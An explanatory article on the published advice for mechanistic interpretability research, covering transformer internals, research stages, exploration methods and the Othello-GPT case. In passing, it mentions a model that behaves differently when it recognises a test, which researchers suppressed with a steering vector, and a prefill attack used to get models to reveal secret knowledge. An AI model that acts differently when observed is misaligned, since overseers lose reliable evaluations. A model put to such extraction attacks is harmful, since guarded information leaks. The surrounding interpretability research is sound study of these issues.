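# How to do mechanistic interpretability research: the published advice and the evidence behind it

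## What mechanistic interpretability is and who has written advice on it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs are good, and no engineer decides what each weight does. A developer can therefore inspect every weight in a working model and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers record the values a model computes as it runs, change some of them, and try to work out which parts of the network produce which behaviours.

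Since about 2020, people in the field have also published advice on how to do this work. Two recurring names are Chris Olah, who led early work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Most of the advice is about transformer language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, and is hard to follow without a rough idea of how these models compute.

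### How a transformer language model computes

A GPT-type language model predicts what comes next in a text. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nanda and Smith explain in a guide to the field's prerequisites that information flows only forwards through the text, so later tokens can't affect how the model processes earlier ones.

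For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that newcomers still practise on, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The model then applies a series of layers (12 in GPT-2 Small), each with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every position so far, draws information from the heavily weighted ones, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result to the stream.

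Since every component adds to the stream, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

The last step turns this final vector, *x*, into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Ignoring a rescaling step, the logit of a token *t* is the dot product *u*ₜ · *x*, where *u*ₜ is a learned vector for that token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

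This sum lets researchers split a logit into separate contributions from each head and each MLP and see which of them raised it. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 Small is given a text in which John and Mary went shopping and John handed some milk to someone. The text stops just before that person's name, and the model predicts "Mary". Researchers usually measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't show whether the model gives another word, such as "the", a higher probability than either.

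### The basic vocabulary

An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes from an input. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token is the name of a variable corresponding to a list" (examples from Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*). Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated this in *Zoom In* as a claim about networks in general. The strength of the feature on a given input is then how far the activation vector extends in that direction.

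A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour, though Nanda concedes that the term is fuzzy. Olah's group defined it as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they traced how detectors for lines and simple curves feed into better curve detectors, which feed into detectors for circles and spirals. In language models, researchers have more often described circuits as connections between whole attention heads and MLPs.

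Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more than *n* features in a space of *n* dimensions. A space of several hundred dimensions can hold a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, and the slight overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

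Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the basic version, training minimises

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

where the *d*ᵢ are the dictionary directions and the *f*ᵢ say how strongly each one is present. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers guess at its meaning by reading the texts on which it is most active.

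Probing tests something narrower, whether a model's activations contain information about a particular property. The researcher picks the property in advance, collects inputs with and without it, records the activations, and trains a small classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. A good score shows that the information is present but does not show that the model uses it.

To make a steering vector, a beginner might write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, average the activations at a middle layer for each set, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model generates text should make the text more cheerful. Steering is one kind of intervention, an experiment in which someone edits an activation partway through a run and lets the run continue. Two other common kinds are ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for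 example by setting it to zero or to its average, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input.

### The guides, in order of date

*Zoom In*, an essay about image models by six authors at OpenAI, appeared in the online journal *Distill* on 10 March 2020. Its three central claims, labelled "speculative", are that features are the basic units of networks, that weights link features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. The authors also meant these claims as advice to study networks in small pieces and close up, as a biologist looks at cells.

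Nanda wrote the first guides for beginners. He had studied at Cambridge and worked with Olah at Anthropic, and by the time of his interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he was working independently and writing teaching material for the field. He posted the glossary on 21 December 2022, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* four days later, and a quickstart guide for a weekend hackathon at the end of January 2023.

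Olah wrote about method again in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note with his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn that Anthropic published on 8 March 2024. They defend looking at examples and patterns in a field too young for researchers to know which numbers are worth measuring.

Nanda's advice on doing research, as opposed to getting started, dates from 2025. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), published on 26 April, divides a project into stages. *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), published a day later, describes the habits of mind he thinks a researcher needs. A third post, in May, covers research taste. In September he brought much of this together in a long guide for newcomers, with a timetable, exercises and recommended tools. He expected the pages on using language models as tutors to go out of date quickly, and the models he recommends there are now several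 generations old.

In December 2025 the debate turned to the field's goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would work on problems where partial understanding is enough to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from around the same time, Nanda (2025) described the post and a companion piece as his account of his team's thinking. Leo Gao of OpenAI responded on 5 December with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing for continued work towards full understanding.

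Advice also appears in academic position papers. The broadest is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and many other institutions. Nanda, one of its authors, has cautioned newcomers against deferring to it too much, because strongly opinionated people each wrote their own sections. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 borrow standards from statistics or from the philosophy of science, with the latter group treating interpretability as a natural science of artificial objects. In another body of academic work, which grew out of research on language, researchers call for a formal account of what it means for an explanation to match a network.

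### What the advice rests on

The advice rests mostly on experience. Nanda bases his account of the research process on having supervised more than 20 papers, and in *How I Think About My Research Process* he warns that his subjective experience colours all of it and that it may not carry over to other people. Twenty papers is a lot of supervision for so young a field, but the count includes only projects that ended in a paper, so it is a better guide to what successful projects looked like than to why others failed. He credits a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as co-author of the post, but it worked from his old blog posts and a long voice memo, so it did not add a second researcher's experience.

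The other texts rest on narrower evidence. Olah and his co-authors on *Zoom In* cite thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, but they drew their examples from a single image model and said they had only begun to explore it. Olah and Jermyn call their thoughts opinionated and argue largely from the history of science. They include one cautionary case from their own group, in which a change to the training of sparse autoencoders looked promising in the summary statistics until someone inspected the features. Gao wrote in a comment under his post that it was his personal opinion and did not necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. His main evidence of progress is that team's work on finding simpler circuits.

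The Google DeepMind post opens with an example in which Anthropic researchers used a steering vector to stop a model from behaving differently when it recognised a test. In a footnote, the team says that the example is only an illustration and that its views are really based on what it learned over many research projects. This is honest, but it makes the advice hard to check, because a flaw in the example would not undermine the argument and the post has no tally of the projects to test it against.

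These writers are not independent of one another. Nanda learned the field under Olah, leads the team behind the pragmatic vision, co-wrote the paper on open problems, and commented on a draft of Gao's reply. The DeepMind team thanks about ten people for making its points earlier. Agreement among several guides is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the writers were strangers. Their open disagreements are probably more informative, because they know each other's work so well.

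None of these authors compares researchers who followed the advice with those who did not, and such a study would be hard to run. Many individual recommendations are easier to test because they imply that one technique will outperform another on a specific task, or that a certain kind of evidence will mislead. Researchers have run experiments on quite a few of these.

### What counts as "mechanistic"

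Researchers have no agreed definition of mechanistic interpretability. In his 2022 glossary, Nanda defined it as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms that a person can understand, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Gao's goal of fully understanding how networks work is similar, though he admits that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding".

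By 2025 Nanda and his team had moved to a much wider definition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, "mechanistic" means only that the work uses a model's weights or activations, and "interpretability" means that it aims to understand or explain behaviour. Crossing the two gives four kinds of work:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Work with model internals, such as steering a model or monitoring it with probes |
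| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

The team chose the wide definition deliberately, noting that the old one would exclude much of what people in the field already do. For example, the team thinks sparse autoencoders don't count as reverse engineering, both because they reconstruct activations too inaccurately and because they describe what a network represents without explaining how it computes. The team now also takes on work that uses a model's internals without explaining the model, such as steering, and work that explains a model without using its internals, such as reading its reasoning.

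Many readers of the older papers took "mechanistic" to also imply a causal demonstration. On that reading, researchers who find a direction that seems to represent a concept must also show that changing it alters the model's behaviour in the predicted way. Nanda accepts that the meaning has drifted. He separately asks whether a piece of work uses the model's internals and whether it is rigorous. He cares about both, and regards causal intervention as one strong form of rigour among others.

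A researcher who picks out a few attractive features and describes them has used the model's internals without testing anything, whereas one who changes a prompt one detail at a time and records what the model does has run a causal experiment without examining the internals. The DeepMind team once expected work on internals to be inherently more rigorous, but reports that it no longer thinks so, partly because of how well black-box methods performed. In work on getting models to reveal secret knowledge, the best technique was a prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model complete it.

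## The stages of a research project

A project can begin with only a general interest, such as how chatbots differ from the models they came from. Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* divides the work from that point to a published claim into four stages, based on how much the researcher knows so far.

| Stage | Begins when | Goal | Question to keep asking | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
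| Ideation | The researcher needs a problem | Choose a problem or an area | "What would success look like here?" | Hunting for the best possible project instead of starting one |
| Exploration | The researcher has a problem but no precise question | Gain information | "Am I getting enough information per unit time?" | Believing that a clear hypothesis should already exist |
| Understanding | The researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would bear on it | Find out whether it is true | "What am I learning and is it relevant?" | Too little scepticism about one's own results |
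| Distillation | The evidence has more or less convinced the researcher, either way | Reduce the findings to a few well-supported claims and communicate them | "What could I be missing?" | Leaving the writing to the last minute, or picking claims to please reviewers |

For ideation and distillation Nanda gives several questions, of which these are the most general.

Ideation can mean a long search across several areas, or no search if a mentor supplies the problem. Nanda recommends that newcomers keep this stage short for their first project or two. They read only a few key papers, then take a mentor's suggestion or repeat and extend a published experiment. Choosing well without help takes what he calls research taste, intuitions about which problems and experiments will be fruitful. His team has since adopted a more pragmatic approach, which has narrowed its choice of problems. In his talk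 on that change, Nanda favoured problems with a proxy task, an objective test available today that tracks progress towards the team's real goal.

Distillation usually takes further experiments as well as writing, such as sanity checks, better statistics and comparisons with stronger rival methods. Researchers only had to convince themselves during the understanding stage, but now they have to convince sceptical readers who saw none of the work. Nanda tells the people he supervises to start distilling about a month before a conference deadline, because drafting tends to expose missing experiments.

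### Why beginners get stuck

Nanda thinks junior researchers stall early in a project because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. If they think of research as testing hypotheses, they expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel like failures without them. Nanda says it is normal to lack both, and estimates that researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan is.

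Researchers can ease the discomfort of exploration by measuring their progress by what they learn each day, even when they are no closer to a result. Nanda also warns against escaping that discomfort by adopting the first plausible hypothesis and testing it straight away, because the true explanation is usually one that nobody on the project has thought of yet.

This is a supervisor's opinion, and beginners stall for other reasons too. They may lack the coding skill to try things quickly, or they may have picked a problem with nothing interesting in it. All of these causes probably feel much the same to the beginner. But trying the advice takes only a few days of open exploration, so little is lost if the diagnosis is wrong.

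More experienced researchers make the opposite mistake. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. In Nanda's terms, they moved on to distillation before they had finished the understanding stage.

### One project from idea to claim

Nanda gives two questions from a project on chat models, one for the exploration stage and one for the understanding stage. The surrounding steps and all the results here are illustrative.

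Suppose a researcher looking for a problem chooses chat fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a model that continues any text into one that answers users. This choice is enough for the ideation stage because developers often publish a model from before this training alongside the finished chat model, so the two are easy to compare.

Exploration starts from Nanda's question, "what changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?" No single experiment could answer it. The researcher gives the same prompts to the models from before and after fine-tuning, reads the replies, and looks at where the attention heads draw information from. Another option is to train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes each dictionary entry as having one strength on a given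 input but a separate direction in each model, so a researcher can look for entries that matter in only one model.

Suppose the attention patterns show that several heads attend heavily to the end-of-turn token as the chat model begins its reply. This special token, which separates the user's message from the model's response, is identical in every conversation. Earlier layers must therefore have moved any information specific to the request there from the user's words. The researcher can now ask the better question of where the model stores information about the request. Nanda thinks that finding the right kind of question is often most of the work of exploration, and that a precise hypothesis then comes easily.

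The hypothesis in his example is that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the end-of-turn token. The understanding stage begins with this hypothesis, because the researcher can now say what would count as evidence. A probe on the activations at that token might distinguish cooking requests from coding requests. To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher uses activation patching, running the model on a coding request but replacing the activations at the end-of-turn token with those from a cooking request. The reply should drift towards cooking if the model relies on a summary stored there, and stay on code if it draws directly on the user's words.

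If the reply shifts towards cooking but still contains a variable name from the coding request, the hypothesis is partly right, and the researcher goes back to exploring to find out which kinds of information take which route.

The final claim is narrower than the hypothesis. The researcher might claim that, in three named chat models, the topic of a request reaches the reply mainly through the end-of-turn token, while names and numbers come directly from the user's words. To persuade readers, the researcher would need to test many randomly chosen prompts and compare the results with patching another token near the end of the message. They would also need to repeat the test on the models from before fine-tuning, because otherwise there would be no evidence linking the result to fine-tuning. Most of the original question about what changes in chat fine-tuning would remain open.

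### A timetable for learners

The four stages describe a single project. The timetable in Nanda's September 2025 guide covers a person's first months in the field.

Nanda allows at most one month, or about 200 working hours, for the basics. In that time a learner brushes up on linear algebra, writes a small transformer from scratch, and learns to code the core techniques, including activation patching and probes. Nanda wants people to move on before they feel ready, because they will notice what they don't know once they need it for a project. He thinks academics often make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code.

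The next stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Learners take their problems from other people and don't have to write anything up, so they practise only exploration and understanding. They mostly practise understanding when they extend a paper they have read closely, and exploration when they try to extract a secret word that someone has trained into a model. Nanda asks them to spend at least an hour after each project reviewing what worked and what didn't.

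After that, learners work in sprints of one to two weeks and decide at the end of each whether to continue. They switch to something else unless the project looks truly promising, because Nanda expects many of these projects to fail and knows that people get stuck on work they are reluctant to abandon. A project that still looks promising after each sprint grows into a long one.

The rule makes sense for learners, because even an abandoned project gives them practice. It would be a worse way to choose research in general, since it favours problems that show promise within two weeks. Nanda also warns that people who switch too readily may never learn how to get unstuck. He leaves readers to work out whether they tend to quit too early or too late, and to ignore advice meant for people with the opposite tendency.

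### Feedback loops and priorities

Ideation is the first stage of a project, but Nanda puts it almost last in the learning timetable because he orders skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they did well. Learners get feedback on writing, running and debugging experiments within minutes or hours. Feedback on exploring without getting stuck, or on writing up a result, takes days. It takes weeks to find out whether continuing with a direction was right, and months to find out whether a research idea was good. In four working weeks, a learner who runs ten experiments a day sees about 200 results but, working in sprints, makes only two to four decisions about whether to continue.

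Reading the result of one experiment is a fast skill, but Nanda classes spotting a subtle interpretability illusion, where the result doesn't support the claim, as a slow one. This is probably because a misleading result looks just like a good one at first, so the learner isn't corrected until much later, if ever.

Nanda suggests substitute exercises for the skills that are slowest to learn. Before a meeting, the learner can write down what they expect their mentor to say, then compare it with what the mentor says. They can also read a paper's introduction and predict its methods and results before reading on. Both exercises give feedback the same day. But they also teach the learner to imitate someone else's judgement, and he admits that many mentors have poor research taste.

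The same reasoning applies within a project. Nanda defines a feedback loop as the process from thinking of an experiment to seeing its result. When each result determines the next experiment, researchers can't run these loops in parallel, so the length of each loop limits the project's pace. Nanda recommends testing code on a small model first, training on a little data to see whether there is any effect, and working in a notebook, a program that keeps models loaded in memory while the researcher reruns small pieces of code. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in its guide *you and your research agent* that most AI coding agents at the time ran whole scripts instead, so a trivial error after several minutes of loading meant starting again from the beginning.

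Nanda advises researchers to choose experiments by how much information they expect to gain per unit of time, which usually favors quick, crude experiments over slow, conclusive ones. Speed is a sensible guide during exploration, when it is hard to guess which experiments will be useful but easy to guess which will be quick. By distillation, the researcher may know enough to commit to a long experiment that settles the question. As a rough guide, he suggests that a researcher who has learned nothing new after five hours should probably try another approach, and after two days should seriously consider another project.

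Nanda sets aside time for deciding what to do, separate from the time for doing it. He suggests checking priorities at least once a day and doing a longer review each week. He writes down goals for the whole project, the next few weeks and the next few days.

### Other ways to divide the work

Sharkey and colleagues instead divide the work into steps for analysing a network. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the descriptions by testing whether they predict the network's behaviour. If a description fails, either it or the decomposition is wrong.

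That second possibility is easy to miss with Nanda's stages alone. In the chat example, suppose that patching the end-of-turn token had changed nothing. The model might still spread a summary over several neighbouring tokens, although the obvious conclusion is that it stores none. In that case, the researcher was right about the summary but wrong to treat one token as the unit. A researcher following Nanda's stages would return to exploration, but the stages don't include a step for questioning the choice of units.

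Sharkey and colleagues also describe how researchers usually look for circuits. Researchers choose a task that the model can do, treat the network as a graph of components and connections, and use interventions to find the part of the graph that matters for the task. Then they guess what each component does, test the guess and revise it, often several times. Finally, they check how closely the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour, whether it contains unnecessary parts, and whether anything is missing. The guessing and testing is the least formulaic step, and researchers rely on intuition and custom-made experiments to do it. Much of what Nanda calls exploration and understanding therefore happens in this step.

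*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) offers beginners a roadmap that starts from the type of question. Someone asking whether a model represents one particular property should form a hypothesis and test it, usually with a probe. An alternative is Patchscopes, which inserts the activation being studied into a second prompt written to make the model describe what the activation represents. Patchscopes doesn't require the training that a probe does, and a probe also needs labelled data, but someone has to write a prompt that works, which is hard for abstract properties. Someone who wants to know everything a set of activations represents needs a different method, such as training a sparse autoencoder and having people or language models label the features it finds.

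For a question about how a model produces a behaviour, the roadmap leads to a circuit study much like the one above. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 Small. The researchers who studied this task built their graph from attention heads, leaving out the MLPs, and used patching to identify 26 important heads. They saw that one of these heads attended strongly to the correct name, guessed that it copied the name into the prediction, and tested the guess. Another branch covers universality, or whether the same features and circuits appear in other models or tasks.

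Nanda orders the stages of a project by what the researcher knows, Sharkey and colleagues order the steps in analyzing a network, and Rai and colleagues' roadmap orders the steps in choosing a technique. One project can use all three. On the roadmap, the question about the end-of-turn token calls for a probe, asking how the summary gets there calls for a circuit study, and asking whether other chat models do the same is a question about universality. The roadmap is less useful to someone who does not yet have a question, and Nanda's exploration stage is for people in that position.

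### When a project goes backwards

Real projects rarely go through any of these sequences in order. The researcher in the chat example had to return to exploration after one surprising reply. A critic could fairly ask what the stages describe if people constantly move between them.

Nanda treats the stages as overlapping. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he expects people in the understanding stage to return to exploration when a hypothesis turns out to be badly posed or a result looks strange. Even someone already writing up may have to go back, and he doesn't think this means they did anything wrong. Exploration also includes small, quick tests of passing guesses.

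It is hard to tell from published papers how often this happens. Sharkey and colleagues note that papers on circuits rarely show the cycle of guessing and testing, because researchers present only the final description. Among the exceptions, they cite Nanda's account of his work on Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of a board game. He reached the core results in about 20 hours and published a deliberately unpolished record of his decisions and intermediate results. Beginners who learn what research looks like from finished papers see almost none of this process, which may be one reason they believe they should already have a hypothesis.

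Nanda's reply keeps the stages useful as a way for researchers to judge where they stand, but it also makes the model hard to refute, since any order of events fits it. The stages also help set a standard of evidence, because a striking result on one prompt can justify more exploration while still being a poor basis for a published claim. The model is weakest at the move into distillation, which depends on the researcher feeling fairly convinced. Nanda warns that feeling convinced is very different from being right. A researcher who is easily convinced will move on too soon, and may not find out until someone more sceptical reads the draft.

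## Exploring a model before forming hypotheses

Researchers explore to gain information about a problem before they have a precise claim to test. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda calls this "gaining surface area". The researcher collects observations about a model until some of them suggest a question worth asking. At this stage, researchers want quick experiments whose results they can't predict. Once they have a hypothesis to test, they want an experiment whose result would count for or against it.

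A researcher exploring a model keeps checking whether they are still learning anything, and changes course if they aren't. This distinguishes exploration from aimless tinkering, which can look similar because both involve making a lot of plots and trying odd prompts. Nanda tells newcomers that they don't need a plan at this stage but do still need priorities.

In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda described three modes of research. In the first, he has a guess about how a model works and looks for evidence that confirms it. In the second, he tries to break a result that looks too good. In the third, he is confused, so he plots things and follows whatever makes him curious. He said the third had been the most productive for him. At the time, researchers had looked closely at very few models, which probably made it easier to find something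 new by exploring this way.

### Ways to explore

The simplest way to explore is to read individual cases closely. A researcher takes one prompt, reads the model's answer and any written reasoning, changes one detail of the prompt and looks again. They can also look inside the model as it processes the same prompt. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's last step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Researchers can also try probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to see whether anything surprising comes up.

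Top-activating examples help show what a single neuron or SAE feature responds to. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, sorts them by how strongly they activate the neuron or feature, and reads the top few dozen to find what they have in common. This is quick, but if a neuron responds strongly to one thing and weakly to several others, the top examples will include only the first.

For practice projects, Nanda advises learners to make a new plot every few minutes if their experiments are fast enough, and to try to think of quicker experiments before running one that takes more than half an hour. He says they should change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and can drop the problem after two or three dead ends.

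A researcher who has run out of ideas can set a timer for five minutes and list everything that seems curious about the model. Nanda also recommends keeping a log of findings and a separate document for the most striking ones. Exploration can produce dozens of unexplained results, and connections between them are easier to spot when they are listed together.

### Why explore first

The argument for exploring first is that researchers usually don't know the right question at the beginning. In the chat-model example, the researcher became interested in the end-of-turn token only after seeing attention heads attend to it.

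Nanda advises researchers who face a mysterious result to put most of their probability on explanations they haven't thought of. Suppose a researcher gives explanation A a 20% chance and explanation B a 10% chance, leaving 70% for everything else. An experiment that rules out B and has no bearing on the rest raises A to only about 22% and everything else to about 78%. The researcher would probably have gained more by spending that time looking for other explanations.

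Olah and Jermyn give the example of a physicist in the 1800s listing possible sources of the Sun's energy. The list would have left out nuclear physics, and testing the listed sources against each other would not have corrected the omission. They contrast this with modern gravitational-wave research, where an experiment can test general relativity against a specific alternative because physicists have only a few serious candidates.

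The last premise is that committing to a hypothesis early hides explanations the researcher hasn't considered. A researcher who has settled on a hypothesis chooses prompts and measurements that bear on it, and these may never reveal evidence for a different one. But as Nanda said in the interview with The Inside View, it is hard to notice what is surprising without some idea of what is going on. He suggests keeping more than one hypothesis in mind, perhaps two, and expecting all of them to be wrong.

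The argument therefore supports waiting to commit to a hypothesis, but researchers can start guessing on the first day. It is also weaker when they already have a good list of candidate hypotheses. For example, someone repeating a well-understood experiment on a new model can start testing almost at once.

### Judging what exploration turns up

Much of what exploration produces is qualitative, such as a striking picture or a pattern across examples. Olah and Jermyn argue that this is normal for a young science. The discovery of cells was qualitative, and it took many decades to lead to quantitative tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Their other example is spectral lines, the particular colours of light that each chemical element gives off or absorbs. They say this discovery became quantitative only when Niels Bohr connected the lines to the orbits of electrons, but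 physicists had measured the lines precisely, and had a formula for some of hydrogen's, decades earlier.

Their main worry is about summary statistics, single numbers that stand in for a large amount of data. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation that look completely different when plotted. They complain that interpretability researchers often define a metric, say that it tracks some property, and then measure it very carefully, though error bars don't help if the metric doesn't track the property.

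Olah and Jermyn judge qualitative evidence by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object being studied rather than from noise or the instrument, even if nobody understands it yet. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope showed this kind of structure, and they argue that the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 do too. They add that such a pattern is still good evidence when the researcher has picked it out from many dull ones, since Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first.

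The test works only if the structure has no other source. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. They can look highly structured, but some mostly reproduce the structure of the original image. A researcher therefore has to consider everything in the experiment that could have produced the pattern, including the input and the method.

A researcher can find a real pattern and still misinterpret it. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue about how to interpret the curve-detector weights. Their point about picking examples also applies only to the claim that a pattern exists. Estimating how common the pattern is requires a fair sample.

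### The board inside Othello-GPT

Nanda recorded one exploration, his work on Othello-GPT, from start to finish. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a square board, one playing black and the other white. Each new piece must trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between itself and another of the player's pieces, and the trapped pieces then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type model to predict legal Othello moves from the list of moves so far, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for non-linear probes with one hidden layer. When they adjusted the activations until the non-linear probes' output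 matched a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board.

This looked like evidence that the model stored the board in a non-linear way, which would conflict with the assumption that features are directions. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, published in March 2023, Nanda explains that he was suspicious of this reading because a sufficiently powerful probe could itself compute the board from simpler information. He thought the model might hold simpler linear features that the probe was combining, but he didn't know what they were.

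He started by playing Othello against a computer for up to an hour, and learned that a piece can change colour many times in a game. He had no clear next step, so he measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logits of a few moves. After getting stuck, he plotted attention patterns and saw that some heads attended only to every other move. This was the first clue, but he didn't recognise it as one at the time.

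Next he tried activation patching, which works best with two inputs that differ in one detail. He couldn't think of a principled way to change a move without disrupting the rest of the game, so he took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last. The change made a square he labelled C0 illegal for the next player. He compared neurons between the two versions and narrowed the search to about ten. Copying the activation of just one of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, from the original game into the altered one recovered 75% of the effect on C0's logit.

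Nanda then looked at the 30 moves, out of about 3,000, on which this neuron was most active. Some had a black piece on D1 and a white one on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game, the neuron's activity alternated from move to move. The examples made sense once he relabelled the pieces according to whose turn it was. D1 held an opponent's piece, and E2 held one belonging to the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move if it is empty.

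The relabelling also explains why the linear probes had failed. For a piece on a given square, let *m* be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = *m* × *t*

If the model stores *m* along a direction, a black piece has a value of +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so over a whole game the value along that direction doesn't indicate a piece's colour. A linear probe can't multiply *m* by *t*, but a probe with a hidden layer can do something equivalent. Nanda guessed that the earlier non-linear probes had learned to do this.

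He wanted to check more neurons first but, already late for work, he instead trained separate linear probes for Black's turns and White's. He had never trained a probe before and guessed at the settings, but the probes were almost perfectly accurate. He then reversed one square's value along the probe's direction at a middle layer, and the model predicted legal moves for the changed board. He considered these interventions the weakest part of the work, because they needed some tuning and he had tried only a few cases. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) turned the finding into an academic paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

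The case fits the argument for exploring first fairly well. Li and colleagues had already looked for a linear representation of black and white pieces without finding one. Better tests of the same idea would also have failed, because black and white were the wrong labels. But Nanda already believed that models store features linearly, and Olah had separately predicted that the non-linear probe was relying on something linear underneath. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, had expected a truly non-linear representation. Nanda still had to explore to find the particular feature, because he could not have derived it from his general belief.

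Some of the attractive findings were less clean than they looked. One neuron seemed to detect a diagonal line of pieces. When Nanda checked its full range of activations, he found the line present for nearly all the high activations, but also for many negative ones. He warns that he was lucky to get so much from one short project, and that skipping steps is safer for people with enough experience to know which steps matter.

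### When to stop exploring

The Google DeepMind team thinks curiosity is useful but can keep researchers on an interesting, unimportant problem for months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends time-boxing free exploration, which means fixing its length in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls ambitious. At least every few days, researchers should step back and ask what the main idea is and which threads look promising. When the time is up, they should look for a proxy task that shows the insight is real, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find such a task but want to continue, they should extend only once, for a fixed time.

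One of the team's examples comes from a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from, token by token, and found that the two disagreed mainly at the start of certain sentences. Many of these sentences began with "Wait", where the reasoning model was about to backtrack. The base model could backtrack fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait", so perhaps it lacked only the ability to tell when to backtrack. To test this, the researchers let the base model write the text while the reasoning model decided when to steer it towards backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The team calls its account stylised, so the real project was probably less direct.

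The team acknowledges that a two-week limit might cut short the explorations that lead to the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs. It says researchers can treat two weeks as a check-in and continue if they see signs of progress. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new architectures, needs longer. A commenter on the post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. The team answers such objections by saying that curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies. This is an impression of the field, and the post doesn't count how often long explorations lead to important discoveries.

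### Jack Lindsey's approach

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic lets curiosity guide more of its work. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and prefills until it understands it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

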